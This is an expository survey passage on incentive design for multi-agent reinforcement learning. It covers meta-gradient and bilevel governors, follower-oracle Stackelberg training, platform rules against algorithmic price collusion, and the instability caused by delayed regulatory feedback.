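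The method did less well in a game with movement. Baumann (2022), in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence*, tried it on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect coins on a 3-by-3 grid. An agent earns 1 point for any coin it collects, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2. Over five runs of 250,000 episodes, welfare ended somewhat above zero, the level two greedy agents would reach, but it varied widely, and in one run an agent did much worse than it would have without a governor. Baumann calls the training brittle, even though the governor received each learner's exact value function.

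### The meta-gradient method

*Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduces MetaGrad, a version for larger environments. A meta-gradient is a derivative taken through the steps of a learning process, as in the worked example. MetaGrad's governor is a neural network that observes the state and the agents' actions and returns incentives. The governor learns as follows:

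1. The agents act under the current incentives, and the program records what happens.
2. Each agent updates its policy from this record, using its own reward plus the incentive.
3. The agents act again with their new policies, which produces a second record.
4. The governor measures welfare in the second record and calculates how slightly different incentives in step 1 would have changed it.
5. The governor adjusts its network accordingly. The second record then serves as the first record of the next round.

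The calculation in step 4 is

Σᵢ (∂θ̂ᵢ/∂η)ᵀ (∂J/∂θ̂ᵢ) − ∂ψ/∂η,

where η now stands for the governor's parameters, θ̂ᵢ for agent i's parameters after its update, J for welfare and ψ for the cost of the incentives. The governor in Baumann's rule predicts the effect of an update from the agents' old policies. MetaGrad lets the agents make the update and measures what they do next.

The first test was the Escape Room. An agent earns 10 by leaving through a door, but the door works only if a certain number of other agents pull a lever, and each agent that pulls it loses 1. The governor can give an agent a reward of up to 2 for any action. With five agents and two needed at the lever, the best possible result is just under 26, since three agents earn 10 each, the other two lose 1 each, and the governor gives those two slightly more than 1 each. MetaGrad reached about 26, and with ten agents and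 five needed at the lever it reached about 40, also the best possible result.

For comparison, Yang and colleagues also trained a governor by ordinary reinforcement learning at the same time as the agents, which is formally the AI Economist's method. Only one of eight runs succeeded, and it used the same random seed that had been used to tune the settings. This governor's reward in an episode doesn't reflect the bonuses it paid in that episode, so it can learn only if it happens to repeat a bonus just as the agents begin to respond to the earlier one. In a two-agent Escape Room, Baumann's rule learned more slowly than MetaGrad and was so unstable that the researchers stopped its runs after 6,000 episodes.

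In the second test, Cleanup, two agents earn a reward of 1 for each apple they pick, and apples grow more slowly as waste builds up. An agent clearing waste leaves the apples to the other. MetaGrad learned to reward one agent for cleaning while the other picked apples. Under the ordinary governor, both agents cleaned only occasionally, and welfare stayed low.

The third test was a smaller version of the AI Economist's simulated economy. MetaGrad's taxes produced higher welfare than the ordinary governor's taxes or the US schedule, and MetaGrad did not need a curriculum. Its taxes raised productivity and lowered equality compared with the US schedule. When all methods started with agents already trained without taxes, MetaGrad again beat the ordinary governor, but it beat the US schedule in only three of four runs, and welfare suddenly collapsed in the fourth. The ordinary governor never overtook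 the US schedule, although it had in the original research. Yang and colleagues had rebuilt the ordinary governor from its published description, so part of MetaGrad's lead over it may be due to an imperfect copy.

MetaGrad's advantage was smaller in the economy than in the other tests. Agents in the economy earn something at any tax rate, so even an ordinary governor gets some feedback. In the Escape Room, a bonus of 0.9 is too small to bring anyone to the lever, so an ordinary governor gets the same feedback as it would from a bonus of zero.

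To calculate a meta-gradient, the governor needs to know the agents' parameters and learning rule, because it reproduces each update and differentiates it. The agents' rewards must also change smoothly with the incentive, which is usually true of payments and tax rates but not of bans. Yang and colleagues suggest that a governor without access to the agents could fit a model to each agent's behaviour and differentiate the model instead. For a single learner, *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) simplifies the calculation so that it works with any reinforcement learning method, even if the agent's policy has no parameters to differentiate.

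### How far ahead to look

MetaGrad looks only one update ahead, and the tax economy shows why this may be too short. In one run, welfare peaked after only 1,300 episodes, when high taxes on the skilled agents had made incomes nearly equal. Those agents then learned to work less, and productivity fell to its lowest point around episode 8,900. Taxes raise equality at once but reduce work only gradually, and the governor had first learned to exploit this delay. It later changed its taxes, and productivity recovered between episodes 25,000 and 100,000. Such a slow recovery would be a serious problem in a real economy.

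Research on tuning a single learner has found the same bias. Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, used meta-gradients to set the learning rate of a neural network. Even when they calculated 100 steps ahead, the resulting rates were too small by several orders of magnitude.

In experiments with up to 40 steps, *One Step at a Time* (2021) found that looking further ahead brought the average estimate closer to the truth but made individual estimates noisier. In *An Investigation of the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Meta-Gradients*, Vuorio, Beck and colleagues (2022) add that differentiating through an entire long training process is not feasible, so researchers have to differentiate through only part of it or use methods that don't differentiate through it at all. A governor must therefore choose between a precise estimate of near-term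 effects and a noisy estimate of later ones.

### Differentiating the agents' final response

The governor can also skip the individual updates and ask how a rule changes the behaviour that the agents finally settle on. Researchers call this approach bilevel reinforcement learning, after its outer and inner loops. Let x be the rule, π*(x) the agents' best response and f the governor's objective. The derivative of f through that response is the hypergradient,

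∂f/∂x + (∂π*/∂x)ᵀ ∂f/∂π.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent's best response is to defect when the bonus b is below 1 and to cooperate when it is above 1. The derivative of the best response, ∂π*/∂x, is therefore zero, and so useless to the governor, everywhere except at b = 1, where the response jumps and the derivative does not exist. Every p is a best response at b = 1, so the governor's objective has no single value there.

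The usual answer is entropy regularisation. The AI Economist used it to keep its governor experimenting, but here it applies to the agents. If each agent's payoff includes τ times the entropy of its policy, its best response is to cooperate with probability p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(b−1)/τ)), which is unique and changes smoothly with b. At b = 1, the hypergradient of welfare is 1/τ. The smoothness comes from assuming that agents sometimes choose the worse action. With τ = 1, an agent offered a bonus of 2 still defects 27% of the time. A smaller τ is more accurate for agents that reliably choose the better action, but it brings back the cliff.

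Even with entropy, the agent's problem is not convex, meaning that it lacks the simple bowl shape that makes optimisation easy. Many earlier methods assumed convexity, or a similar property, to guarantee that a hypergradient exists. Yang, Gao and Yuan (2025), in *Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via the Development of Hyper-gradient without Lower-Level Convexity*, do without this assumption. They use the fact that the values of the agent's states under its best response are the only solution of a certain equation, and differentiate that equation. If the rule is a set of rewards r, the derivative of the value of state s is

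∇V*(s) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ∇r(sₜ, aₜ) ],

where the agent starts in s and follows its best response. A governor can estimate this by observing the agent and adding up how much each reward on its path would change with the rule.

The method assumes one agent, finitely many states and actions, an entropy term, and bounded rewards that vary smoothly with the rule. The governor must also solve the agent's problem at least approximately before each update. The average squared hypergradient then shrinks over K updates of the rule, in proportion to 1/K with exact calculations and roughly in proportion to K^(−2/3) with estimates from samples.

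A small hypergradient means only that small changes to the rule would achieve little. In the prisoner's dilemma with τ = 0.1 and no bonus, the hypergradient is about 0.002, so a governor might stop there with a welfare of 2 instead of 6. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* (2026) also relies on entropy to make a black-box agent's response unique.

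The problem is harder when agents affect one another. *Bilevel Optimization over Saddle Points of Zero-Sum Markov Games* (Zheng, King and Lu, 2026) covers two sides with directly opposed interests. Its method replaces the hypergradient with a penalty for departing from equilibrium, and it needs about as many updates as the best single-agent methods. Most agents under a governor have partly shared interests, and the result does not cover them.

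### When several responses are equally good

Wei, Han and Fu (2026), in *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems*, accept that an agent may have several best responses. Their governor chooses payments and the agents' policies together, subject to the constraint that

Σᵢ Vᵢ(πᵢ; xᵢ) − Σᵢ Vᵢ*(xᵢ) ≥ 0.

Vᵢ is what agent i gets from policy πᵢ under the payments xᵢ, and Vᵢ* is the most it could get. The constraint thus requires every policy to be a best response, and the governor picks the one it prefers among the best responses. The algorithm provably converges to a stationary point, where no small permitted change improves the result. The algorithm assumes that the governor knows each agent's decision problem and that no agent's actions affect another agent.

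The method assumes that agents break ties in the governor's favor. In the prisoner's dilemma, a governor relying on this assumption would set the bonus at exactly 1 and expect full cooperation, but agents are indifferent at that bonus and might defect. Oesterle's score S(R) instead assumes that the agents settle on the worst equilibrium. Here a bonus slightly above 1 is enough to break the tie and remove the difference between the two assumptions, as MetaGrad's governor learned in the Escape Room.

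*Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses* (Saxena and Aggarwal, 2026) defines the governor's objective as the average result of one fixed learning algorithm, rather than the result of a best response. This average has a definite value even if the best response is not unique. To avoid differentiating through the algorithm's steps, the paper replaces each reward with a random one whose average equals the original. For example, if rewards never exceed 4 in size, a reward of 1 becomes +8 with probability 56.25% or −8 with probability 43.75%. The rule then affects training only through these probabilities. The governor runs a complete training process, scores the resulting policy, and adjusts the rule so that the random rewards that led to good policies become more likely.

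The agent in this method must also obey a constraint, such as a safety limit. Saxena and Aggarwal assume that rewards and constraints are bounded and vary smoothly with the rule, and that under every rule some policy satisfies the constraint by some margin. They also need technical conditions on the agent's policy and a simulator that can return to earlier states. Under these assumptions, they guarantee a nearly stationary rule and an agent that comes close to earning its best reward and meeting the constraint, up to an error that depends on how flexible its policy is.

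If the governor wants the same accuracy ε for the agent's response and for its own stationarity, the bound on the number of interactions needed for this guarantee grows roughly as 1/ε⁸, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 256. The governor also has to control the agent's training, which it couldn't do with traders on a stock exchange.

### The social gradient

A governor that knows nothing about the agents' costs can sometimes still find the right incentives. In the method of Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Incentive Design without Hypergradients*, each agent i chooses a number xᵢ and pays a charge pᵢ per unit, in addition to a private cost that depends on everyone's choices. (A negative charge is a subsidy.) The governor wants to minimise a social cost Φ(x), and updates each charge by

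new pᵢ = old pᵢ + β ∂Φ/∂xᵢ,

where β is a step size. If more of xᵢ would raise the social cost, the charge on it goes up. The hypergradient would also include the agents' sensitivity to charges, which the governor doesn't know. Vasileiou and colleagues prove that the governor can leave it out and still move in a direction that lowers the social cost.

Suppose a factory has a private cost of (x − 3)²/2 and pays a charge of p per unit of x, so it chooses x = 3 − p. The social cost Φ is (x − 1)²/2. Without a charge, x is 3 and ∂Φ/∂x is 2, so the governor raises p until it reaches 2, where x = 1. If the factory responded half as strongly to the charge, the same rule would stop at p = 4, again with x = 1.

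The proof needs two main assumptions. Each agent's marginal cost must rise steeply enough with its own action, compared with the influence of other agents, that every set of charges leads to exactly one equilibrium. The social cost must be strongly convex, with its minimum inside the range of possible actions. If the governor can also observe the equilibrium, the charges converge to the one set that produces the social optimum from any starting point in a region around that set, which is a stronger guarantee than stationarity.

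A second theorem covers agents that are still learning, using any rule that reliably reaches the equilibrium under fixed charges. It requires the governor to know a safe region for the charges and to take steps that become ever smaller relative to the agents'. In simulations of a five-player network game, the charges converged from all 100 starting points, whether the agents moved towards the equilibrium directly or towards their best replies to one another.

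The governor must still know how Φ changes with the agents' actions, so Φ cannot be the sum of private costs that the governor doesn't know. The method therefore suits a target such as a level of pollution better than it suits social welfare. The method also ignores what the governor spends on subsidies.

The prisoner's dilemma violates both assumptions, since the agents' responses jump at b = 1 and the optimum, p = 1, lies at the edge of the range. Welfare always rises at a rate of 2 with either agent's probability of cooperating, so the governor would keep raising the bonus even after both agents always cooperated.

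## Judging a rule only after the agents have re-learned

The incentive designers in the previous section calculate how agents will respond to a rule. A governor that has time to wait can instead commit to a rule, let the agents adapt, and then measure the result. In the prisoner's dilemma, it would measure a welfare of 2 under a bonus of 0.9 and 6 under a bonus of 1.1, without knowing how the agents learn.

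*Oracles & Followers* (Gerstgrasser and Parkes, 2023) treats this whole cycle as a single episode for the governor. In the initial segment, the agents adapt to the governor's policy and the governor receives no reward. In the final segment, the agents keep the behaviour they have learned, everyone plays the game, and the governor receives its usual reward. Reinforcement learning credits a reward to earlier actions in the same episode, so the governor can learn which of its actions led the agents to behave well. The ordinary governor in the Escape Room could not learn this, because a bonus and its effect fell in different episodes.

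### The follower oracle

Gerstgrasser and Parkes call the adaptation procedure a follower oracle. It takes the governor's policy ρ and returns the agents' response policies, L(ρ). The oracle can be a simulation of learning agents, an optimisation program or a trained neural network. *Large Legislative Models* (2024) uses the same abstraction to define an economic policymaker's objective.

The best policy in the governor's learning problem is also the best rule if the problem includes the agents' best response to every policy the governor tries and scores each policy only against that response. Gerstgrasser and Parkes say the AI Economist meets neither condition, because it changed taxes before the agents had finished learning and rewarded the governor while they were still adapting.

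Theorem 1 also requires that the oracle learn about the governor's policy only by querying it, which means presenting an observation and recording the action the policy chooses. Agents that learn by playing against the governor meet this condition automatically, but a program that computes a best response from the weights of the governor's neural network does not. When the condition holds, each query can be one step of the initial segment, and the governor's problem becomes a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which a single learner sees only part of the state.

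The hidden part of the state contains what the agents have learned so far, which makes the environment stationary again. A simulation can do this by resetting the agents at the start of every episode. The theorem guarantees only that the problem has a form suited to reinforcement learning, not that a particular algorithm will find the best policy.

The governor must also follow the same policy in both segments. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2022) demonstrate why in *Stackelberg POMDP*, which they extended in October 2026. Their governor played a five-round prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets −1 for mutual cooperation and −2 for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator gets −3. A governor that could not tell the segments apart averaged −0.8 per round, which it can earn by defecting once and then copying the agent's previous move. A governor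 that could tell them apart averaged 0, because it answered the queries in a way that led the agent to cooperate, then defected in every round that counted.

The extended paper also proves a more general version of the theorem. If the governor's policy depends only on its observations in the game, the policy earns the same average reward in the constructed problem as it would if the governor committed to it and the agents responded in the specified way. The agents need not reach an equilibrium, but how well the result applies to real agents depends on how accurately the model describes their response.

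### Why learning can fail without the adaptation segment

The initial segment makes episodes long, so a designer may want to omit it and let the agents respond immediately, without the governor seeing the response. Theorem 2 states that two basic methods, tabular Q-learning and policy gradient, can then fail. Tabular Q-learning keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each state, and policy gradient makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them. The proof uses a repeated game with the following payoffs, with the governor's listed first.

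| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Governor cooperates** | 0, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Governor defects** | −1, −3 | −3, −2 |

Each side remembers only what the other did in the previous round. Whatever the agent does, the governor earns 1 more in that round by cooperating than by defecting. But the governor's best policy is to cooperate first and then copy the agent's last move. The agent then does best by cooperating in every round, which gives the governor 0 throughout. Without the threat of retaliation, the agent defects and the governor gets at most −2.

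Suppose the agent responds immediately. If the governor's policy is to copy, the agent never defects, so the governor never encounters a situation where its threat applies. Under the other policies, the agent always defects. The governor then gets −2 for cooperating after a defection and −3 for defecting, so it learns to cooperate. Trying more random actions doesn't help, because the agent responds to the whole policy, so one act of retaliation doesn't change its behaviour.

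With the initial segment, the oracle has to query what the governor does after a defection. If the governor would retaliate, the agent cooperates and the governor earns 0 per round in the final segment. If it would forgive, it earns −2. The governor's reward therefore reflects the cooperation its threat produces, even though it never carries the threat out. The same problem arises with a fine that deters everyone, because a governor that learned only from the fines it collected would have no reason to keep it.

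Gerstgrasser and colleagues give an even smaller example. The governor chooses 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. The agent sees one draw, X, from this policy and copies it. The governor then makes a new draw, A, and earns 2X − A. Its average reward is 2p − p = p, so it should raise p. But if the learning algorithm credits only the second draw, choosing 1 appears to reduce the reward by 1, and p falls. With p starting at 0.5, its average after 1,000 updates was 0.989 when the algorithm credited both draws and 0.011 when it credited only the second.

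These failures affect methods that judge individual actions. Evolutionary strategies, which make random changes to a whole policy and favour those that raise its total score, do not need the initial segment. In Gerstgrasser and Parkes' experiment with a modified prisoner's dilemma, an evolutionary governor succeeded where reinforcement learning failed.

### Agents trained in advance

Training is slow if agents have to learn from scratch in every episode. Gerstgrasser and Parkes instead trained an agent in advance to respond to many possible governors. In each episode of this first stage, the agent faced a different random governor and received that governor's answers to a fixed list of queries, such as what it would do after a defection. They then froze the agent's policy and trained the real governor against it with PPO. The initial segment now contained only the queries.

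The tests used 12 two-player games, including the prisoner's dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken, each played for ten rounds. Players remember only the previous round, so there are five situations to ask about: the first round and the four possible outcomes of the previous one. The governor reached or nearly reached the best possible score in every game after about 50,000 steps, a count that includes the agent's training.

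When the agent learned from scratch by Q-learning, the governor needed at least 500,000 steps, and in most of the harder games it was still well short of the best score after 2 million. Balaguer and colleagues used an evolutionary method and reported scores similar to those of the pre-trained approach after 1.28 billion steps. That is more than 25,000 times as many steps as the pre-trained approach took, but the ratio probably exaggerates the speed-up, because they published no learning curves and their method may have reached those scores much earlier.

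Gerstgrasser and Parkes also froze each trained governor and trained the agent further against it. The agent did not improve, which suggests it had already found a best response. The AI Economist had no such check.

A harder test used the video game Space Invaders. A seller receives five bullets during the game and can fire them or sell them to a buyer, who earns ten times as much as the seller for each alien hit. In the version by Gerstgrasser and colleagues, the average price was 0.66 when the seller committed to its policy first and 0.24 when the buyer did. Each figure is an average over 25 training runs, but all the runs for a given role used the same pre-trained opponent, so the runs do not show how much the result depends on pre-training.

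### A platform that chooses which sellers to show

*Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms* (Brero, Lepore and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to an online shop with two sellers that set prices by Q-learning. Such sellers can learn to keep prices high without an agreement. The governor sets a price threshold and hides any seller whose price is above it. Its objective is to maximize consumer surplus, the value shoppers get from their purchases minus what they pay.

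Each episode gave the sellers 50,000 rounds to adapt and then scored 30 rounds. Surplus rose close to its maximum of about 0.94, well above the surplus under the best existing hand-made rule. Governors that learned alongside the sellers and received a reward in every round did not beat that rule.

However, the sellers had not quite finished learning, as they still chose a random price about 60% of the time after 50,000 rounds. The researchers turned off these random choices for the scoring. The learned rules were also fragile. A fixed threshold just above the sellers' cost works well until the cost rises. The platform then hides both sellers, and surplus falls to zero. A threshold that varied with current prices did much better, but only if the researchers had mixed random prices into the scoring rounds during training.

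In the 2026 experiments, Gerstgrasser and colleagues hid the sellers' cost, which was either 1 or 1.5, from the governor. Over 25 training runs, the learned rules produced an average surplus of 0.697, 8.4% more than the best fixed threshold. A simple hand-written rule did better, with 0.736. It sets the threshold at the lower of the two prices but keeps it between 1.31 and 1.55. The median learned rule scored slightly higher, at 0.743, but five poor runs pulled the average down. The researchers found the hand-written rule's two limits by trying all 120 combinations, whereas each training run tried 10,000 rules.

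### What waiting costs

If the agents need 10,000 steps to settle in each trial and the governor needs 10,000 trials, training takes 100 million steps. This is feasible in a simulation. Brero and colleagues ran 50 million steps in 18 hours on one processor core, so 100 million would take a day and a half at that rate. On a live platform where sellers change prices once a minute, each trial would take a week and training would take 190 years. Many trials would also impose bad rules on real sellers and customers.

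The example may even be optimistic. In the 2026 experiments, the simulation normally treated the sellers as settled only when their preferred prices had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 rounds. A training run needed the sellers to settle 20,000 times, which took at least 2 billion rounds. Even then, stable prices do not prove that the sellers have reached an equilibrium. In a separate auction experiment, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let bidders send one of two messages before the auctioneer made its offers. They checked for equilibrium directly, by continuing until no bidder could gain more than 0.05 by switching to a different fixed message. Allowing the messages raised welfare from 0.38 to 0.44, the highest possible, in all 25 runs.

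A governor could save time by letting agents keep what they have learned when the rule changes. If the change is small, they should have little to re-learn. Gerstgrasser and Parkes tried this in a game where both players want to choose the same option, but the governor prefers A and the agent prefers B. The two could get stuck on B, because once the agent had learned to choose B, the governor had a reason to keep choosing it too.

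Rewarding the governor during the adaptation segment causes a different error. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' version of this game, the governor gets 2 if both choose A and 1 if both choose B, but the agent gains so little from A that it is slow to learn to choose it. The governor obtained 2 in all 25 runs when only the final segment counted, but in only five when the adaptation segment counted too. With the adaptation segment counted and a penalty of 5 for each mismatch, it obtained 2 in none.

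A governor that has to live through the learning period may still be right to count it. With the penalty, each mismatched round under A gives the governor 6 less than matching on B, and each matched round on A gives it 1 more. If the agent would choose B immediately, A is better only if it stays in force long enough to produce more than six matched rounds for every mismatched one.

Pre-trained agents reduce the wait to a few queries per trial. But they have learned to respond only to the kinds of policy used in training, and the governor may learn to exploit their errors, as it may with errors in Wang's model of the agent. Wang gives no bound on the resulting gap between the governor's calculated and actual payoffs. A short list of queries can also miss differences between policies. Five answers fully describe the policy of a governor that faces five situations, but not the policy of one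 that reacts to months of market data. The pre-training method also covers only one agent, and Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave to future work the case of several agents that respond to one another.

Other recent methods try to reduce the wait without pre-training. *Improved Sample Complexity Analysis For First Order Bilevel Reinforcement Learning* (2026) updates the governor and the agent in a single loop instead of waiting for the agent to settle after every change. The number of samples needed to bring the average squared gradient down to about ε grows roughly as 1/ε², compared with 1/ε³ for an earlier method. *Reward-Estimated Hypergradient for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Black-Box Follower* infers the agent's rewards from its best response and uses them to estimate the effect of changing the rule, but the agent still has to settle into that response first.

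### Which equilibrium the agents reach

A rule can create several equilibria, and the governor's score depends on which one the simulated agents reach. Suppose rule A leads to a welfare of 10 in one equilibrium and 0 in the other, while rule B always leads to 6. If the simulated agents reach the good equilibrium 80% of the time, A scores 8 on average and the governor chooses it. If real agents reach it only half the time, A yields 5 on average and B would have been better. More training cannot correct this error, because the governor has already found the best rule for the simulated agents.

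Learning agents may not reach an equilibrium even when there is only one. When the sellers' cost is 1, the hand-written platform rule has a single equilibrium for one round of play without randomized prices, in which both sellers charge 1.31. The Q-learning sellers settled there in 20 of 25 trials and at higher prices in the other five. The same rule produced a surplus of 0.867 in most trials but only 0.643 in the worst, so a single trial could be very misleading.

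One of the best learned rules led the sellers to 1.31 in all 25 trials. It treats equal prices as the hand-written rule does and differs only for some pairs of unequal prices, which affect what sellers experience while they explore. The governor had learned to guide the sellers' learning as well as to set a good equilibrium. Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave open whether this advantage would hold for sellers that learn by another method.

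A governor can protect itself by planning for the worst equilibrium, as Oesterle's score S(R) does. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) takes the same approach, on the grounds that the governor should not expect several agents to settle on its favourite equilibrium. *Evolutionarily Stable Stackelberg Equilibrium* (2026) considers only equilibria that are evolutionarily stable, meaning a small group of deviating agents cannot upset them, and lets the governor plan for the best or the worst of these. Planning for the worst can be too cautious, since it would reject rule A even if the bad equilibrium almost never occurred. It is also hard to compute. Gerstgrasser and colleagues cite a proof by Coniglio and colleagues (2020) that finding the best commitment on this basis is NP-hard even in one-shot games with only two agents and known payoffs.

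Gradient methods need a definite choice of equilibrium for a different reason. *Induced Stackelberg Equilibrium Seeking via Iterative Tikhonov Regularization* (2026) gives a two-agent example in which the governor's problem is ambiguous without a selection rule, and standard gradient methods may fail. *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks* (Thoma, Piliouras and Marris, 2026) selects the most random correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each agent, and no agent gains by ignoring it. If agents are allowed to gain slightly from deviating, the selected equilibrium is unique and almost always changes smoothly with the governor's rule. A network trained in advance to predict this equilibrium can therefore replace the learning agents. For each type of problem, the researchers trained a single governor to handle games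 with two to sixteen actions per player.

But real agents have no particular reason to choose the most random equilibrium. Suppose two friends want to eat together but prefer different restaurants. Eating together is worth 2 to the friend who prefers the chosen restaurant and 1 to the other, and eating apart is worth nothing to either. In the most random correlated equilibrium, they eat apart about 41% of the time. A governor that expected this might pay to fix a problem that the friends could solve by talking to each other.

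## A regulator that acts on late information, and how fast rules should change

The governors in the previous section waited for the agents to settle before measuring anything. Many real regulators adjust enforcement while the agents are still adapting, using reports that are weeks or months old. In *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, Itkin (2026) asks whether this delay alone can destabilise a system, without any outside shock or coordination among the agents.

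### Correcting a state that has already passed

Suppose a platform wants 40% of its sellers to use an aggressive sales tactic, because fewer would mean too little competition and more would drive customers away. It tightens enforcement when its latest report shows a higher share and relaxes it when the report shows a lower one. Each week, this lowers or raises the share by the gap between the reported share and the target. The reports are two weeks old, and in week 0 the share jumps from 40% to 50%.

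| Week | Actual share | Share in the report | Resulting change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 0 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | −10 |
| 3 | 40% | 50% | −10 |
| 4 | 30% | 50% | −10 |
| 5 | 20% | 40% | 0 |
| 6 | 20% | 30% | +10 |
| 7 | 30% | 20% | +20 |
| 8 | 50% | 20% | +20 |
| 9 | 70% | 30% | +10 |
| 10 | 80% | 50% | −10 |

The share is back on target in week 3, but the platform tightens enforcement twice more because its reports still describe weeks 1 and 2. The same delay then causes it to relax enforcement for too long, and the second swing is larger than the first. With current reports, it would have solved the problem in one week.

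If the platform corrected only a quarter of the reported gap, the share would dip to 38.6% and then return to 40%. With a two-week delay, the swings die out as long as the platform corrects less than about 62% of the gap. With a ten-week delay, the limit is about 15%.

The platform could also follow Oesterle's advice and wait to see the effect of one change before making the next. It would then tighten in week 2 and do nothing until week 5, when the report for week 3 arrives and shows 40%. Despite the delay, it would need no further correction. This works because the sellers react fully within a week. If they took a month, the platform would have to wait a month longer.

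### The critical delay

Itkin's mathematical model has a large population in which a share x of the agents behaves "radically" and the rest conform. Radical behaviour pays a more than conforming, but the governor punishes it with probability p, at a cost of C to the agent. The governor bases p on the share it observed Δ time units ago. The share changes at the rate

dx/dt = x(1 − x)[a − C p(x(t − Δ))], with p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(x − x_c))).

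This is a replicator equation, a standard model in which a behaviour spreads when it has a higher payoff than the alternative. The probability of punishment is 50% when the observed share is x_c. The sharpness k determines how abruptly the governor switches from tolerance to punishment around that point.

The share stops changing when the expected punishment equals the gain, so that Cp = a. In Itkin's main example, a is 2, C is 7, k is 10 and x_c is 0.72, which puts this equilibrium x* at about 63%. Without a delay, the share returns to x* after any small disturbance. With a delay, a small deviation v from x* follows

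dv/dt = −b v(t − Δ), where b = C x*(1 − x*) p′(x*).

The deviation dies out only if bΔ is less than π/2, so the critical delay is π/(2b), or about 0.47 time units in the example. At that delay, one oscillation takes four times as long as the delay, so the governor's response arrives a quarter of a cycle late. It pushes hardest as the share passes through x*, where no correction is needed.

Stronger responses lower the critical delay. Doubling the sharpness in the example reduces it from 0.47 to 0.25. Doubling the punishment reduces it to 0.37, but also lowers the equilibrium share from 63% to 54%. Itkin states that the critical delay also falls as radical behaviour becomes more profitable, but his formula gives this result only up to a point. If a rises from 2 to 6, the critical delay increases to about 2.

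Beyond the critical delay, the share oscillates around x*. Itkin proves that these oscillations start small, grow gradually with the delay and stay bounded, for every choice of parameters that gives an equilibrium between 0 and 1. But Itkin also cites work by Iijima (2012) on a class of step-by-step dynamics in which the equilibrium stays stable however long the delay is.

### Agents that ignore, react or learn

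Itkin then simulated 240 agents in a network of six communities. At each step, every agent chooses loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. More radical behaviour earns more, especially among active neighbours, but carries a larger penalty if the governor punishes it. The governor averages the agents' activity, giving more weight to the more visible agents, and sets the probability of punishment from the average it recorded Δ steps earlier. This probability is also proportional to the governor's force u, which is normally 1.

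The main experiment compared three kinds of agents. Fixed agents choose at random with constant probabilities, including 8% for radical behaviour. Reactive agents have no memory and apply a simple threshold rule to what they currently observe. Q-learning agents are the third kind. Each run lasted 500 steps, and Itkin called it a runaway if the share of radicals exceeded 40% at any time in the second half. The table shows the percentage of runaways among 50 runs.

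| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Q-learning agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

"Runaway" is a rather dramatic name, since radicals never averaged more than 30% of the population over the second half of such a run. The rates also depend on the 40% limit. With a limit of 50%, the reactive agents' rate at a delay of 20 would be 64%, although the three kinds of agents would keep the same order.

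The fixed agents have a perfect record because of how they are designed. If each of 240 agents is radical 8% of the time, the radical share will practically never reach 40%, whatever the governor does. The same design also prevents the governor from improving their behaviour.

Reactive agents were completely stable without a delay and stable in 90% of runs with a two-step delay. With a three-step delay, 62% of runs were runaways. These agents become radical whenever the alarm is low, so many of them are radical by the time the governor registers the change, and the punishment then drives them all back at once.

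Itkin attributes the Q-learners' better results to memory. An agent that has often been punished for radical behaviour gives it a low estimated value, so it does not exploit every quiet period. This is plausible, but unlike the reactive agents, the Q-learners also chose at random 8% of the time and each had its own table of values, so they were less likely to switch all at once. A test with reactive agents that also made random choices would help separate these explanations. Without a delay, the Q-learners were less stable than the reactive agents, and only about 42% of their runs were stable.

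Itkin ran two further experiments with Q-learners. With sharpness fixed at 20, the runaway rate rose from 10% with no delay to 72% with a delay of 30 steps. With the delay fixed at 15 steps, it rose from 16% at a sharpness of 3 to 64% at a sharpness of 40, with the largest increase between 7 and 10. Both experiments kept the force at 1, so neither tested the formula's prediction that harsher punishment reduces stability.

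### A regulator that learns under the same delay

In the last experiment, the governor learned as well. At each step, a Q-learning regulator chose a force from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. Its information was six steps old, and its reward was

−(share of radicals) − 0.1 × (force).

| Agents | Regulator | Stable | Oscillating | Runaway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | constant force | 92% | 8% | 0% |
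| Q-learning | constant force | 36% | 32% | 32% |
| Q-learning | learning | 40% | 40% | 20% |

Each row covers 50 runs with different random seeds, and the learning regulator reduced runaways from 16 to 10. A rough 95% confidence interval for the reduction is −5 to 29 percentage points, and Itkin calls the experiment exploratory for this reason. He suggests that a regulator with late information may be able to turn runaways into milder oscillations but not restore stability.

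The regulator's objective may explain part of this. A share that swings between 10% and 50% incurs the same average penalty as a steady 30%, so the regulator had no direct incentive to prevent swings. It also had no memory of the forces it had recently applied. With that information, it could have estimated how the agents had changed since its latest report, much as the platform in the first example could have allowed for the enforcement it had already tightened. Itkin's result therefore does not establish a limit on what a learning regulator can do under a delay.

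### Relative speed and leadership

The stability condition depends on bΔ, the delay multiplied by the speed of the agents' response. A month's delay is harmless if agents take years to react to a change in enforcement, but destabilizing if they react overnight. Even a governor with perfectly current information has to consider how quickly agents react when it decides how often to change its rules.

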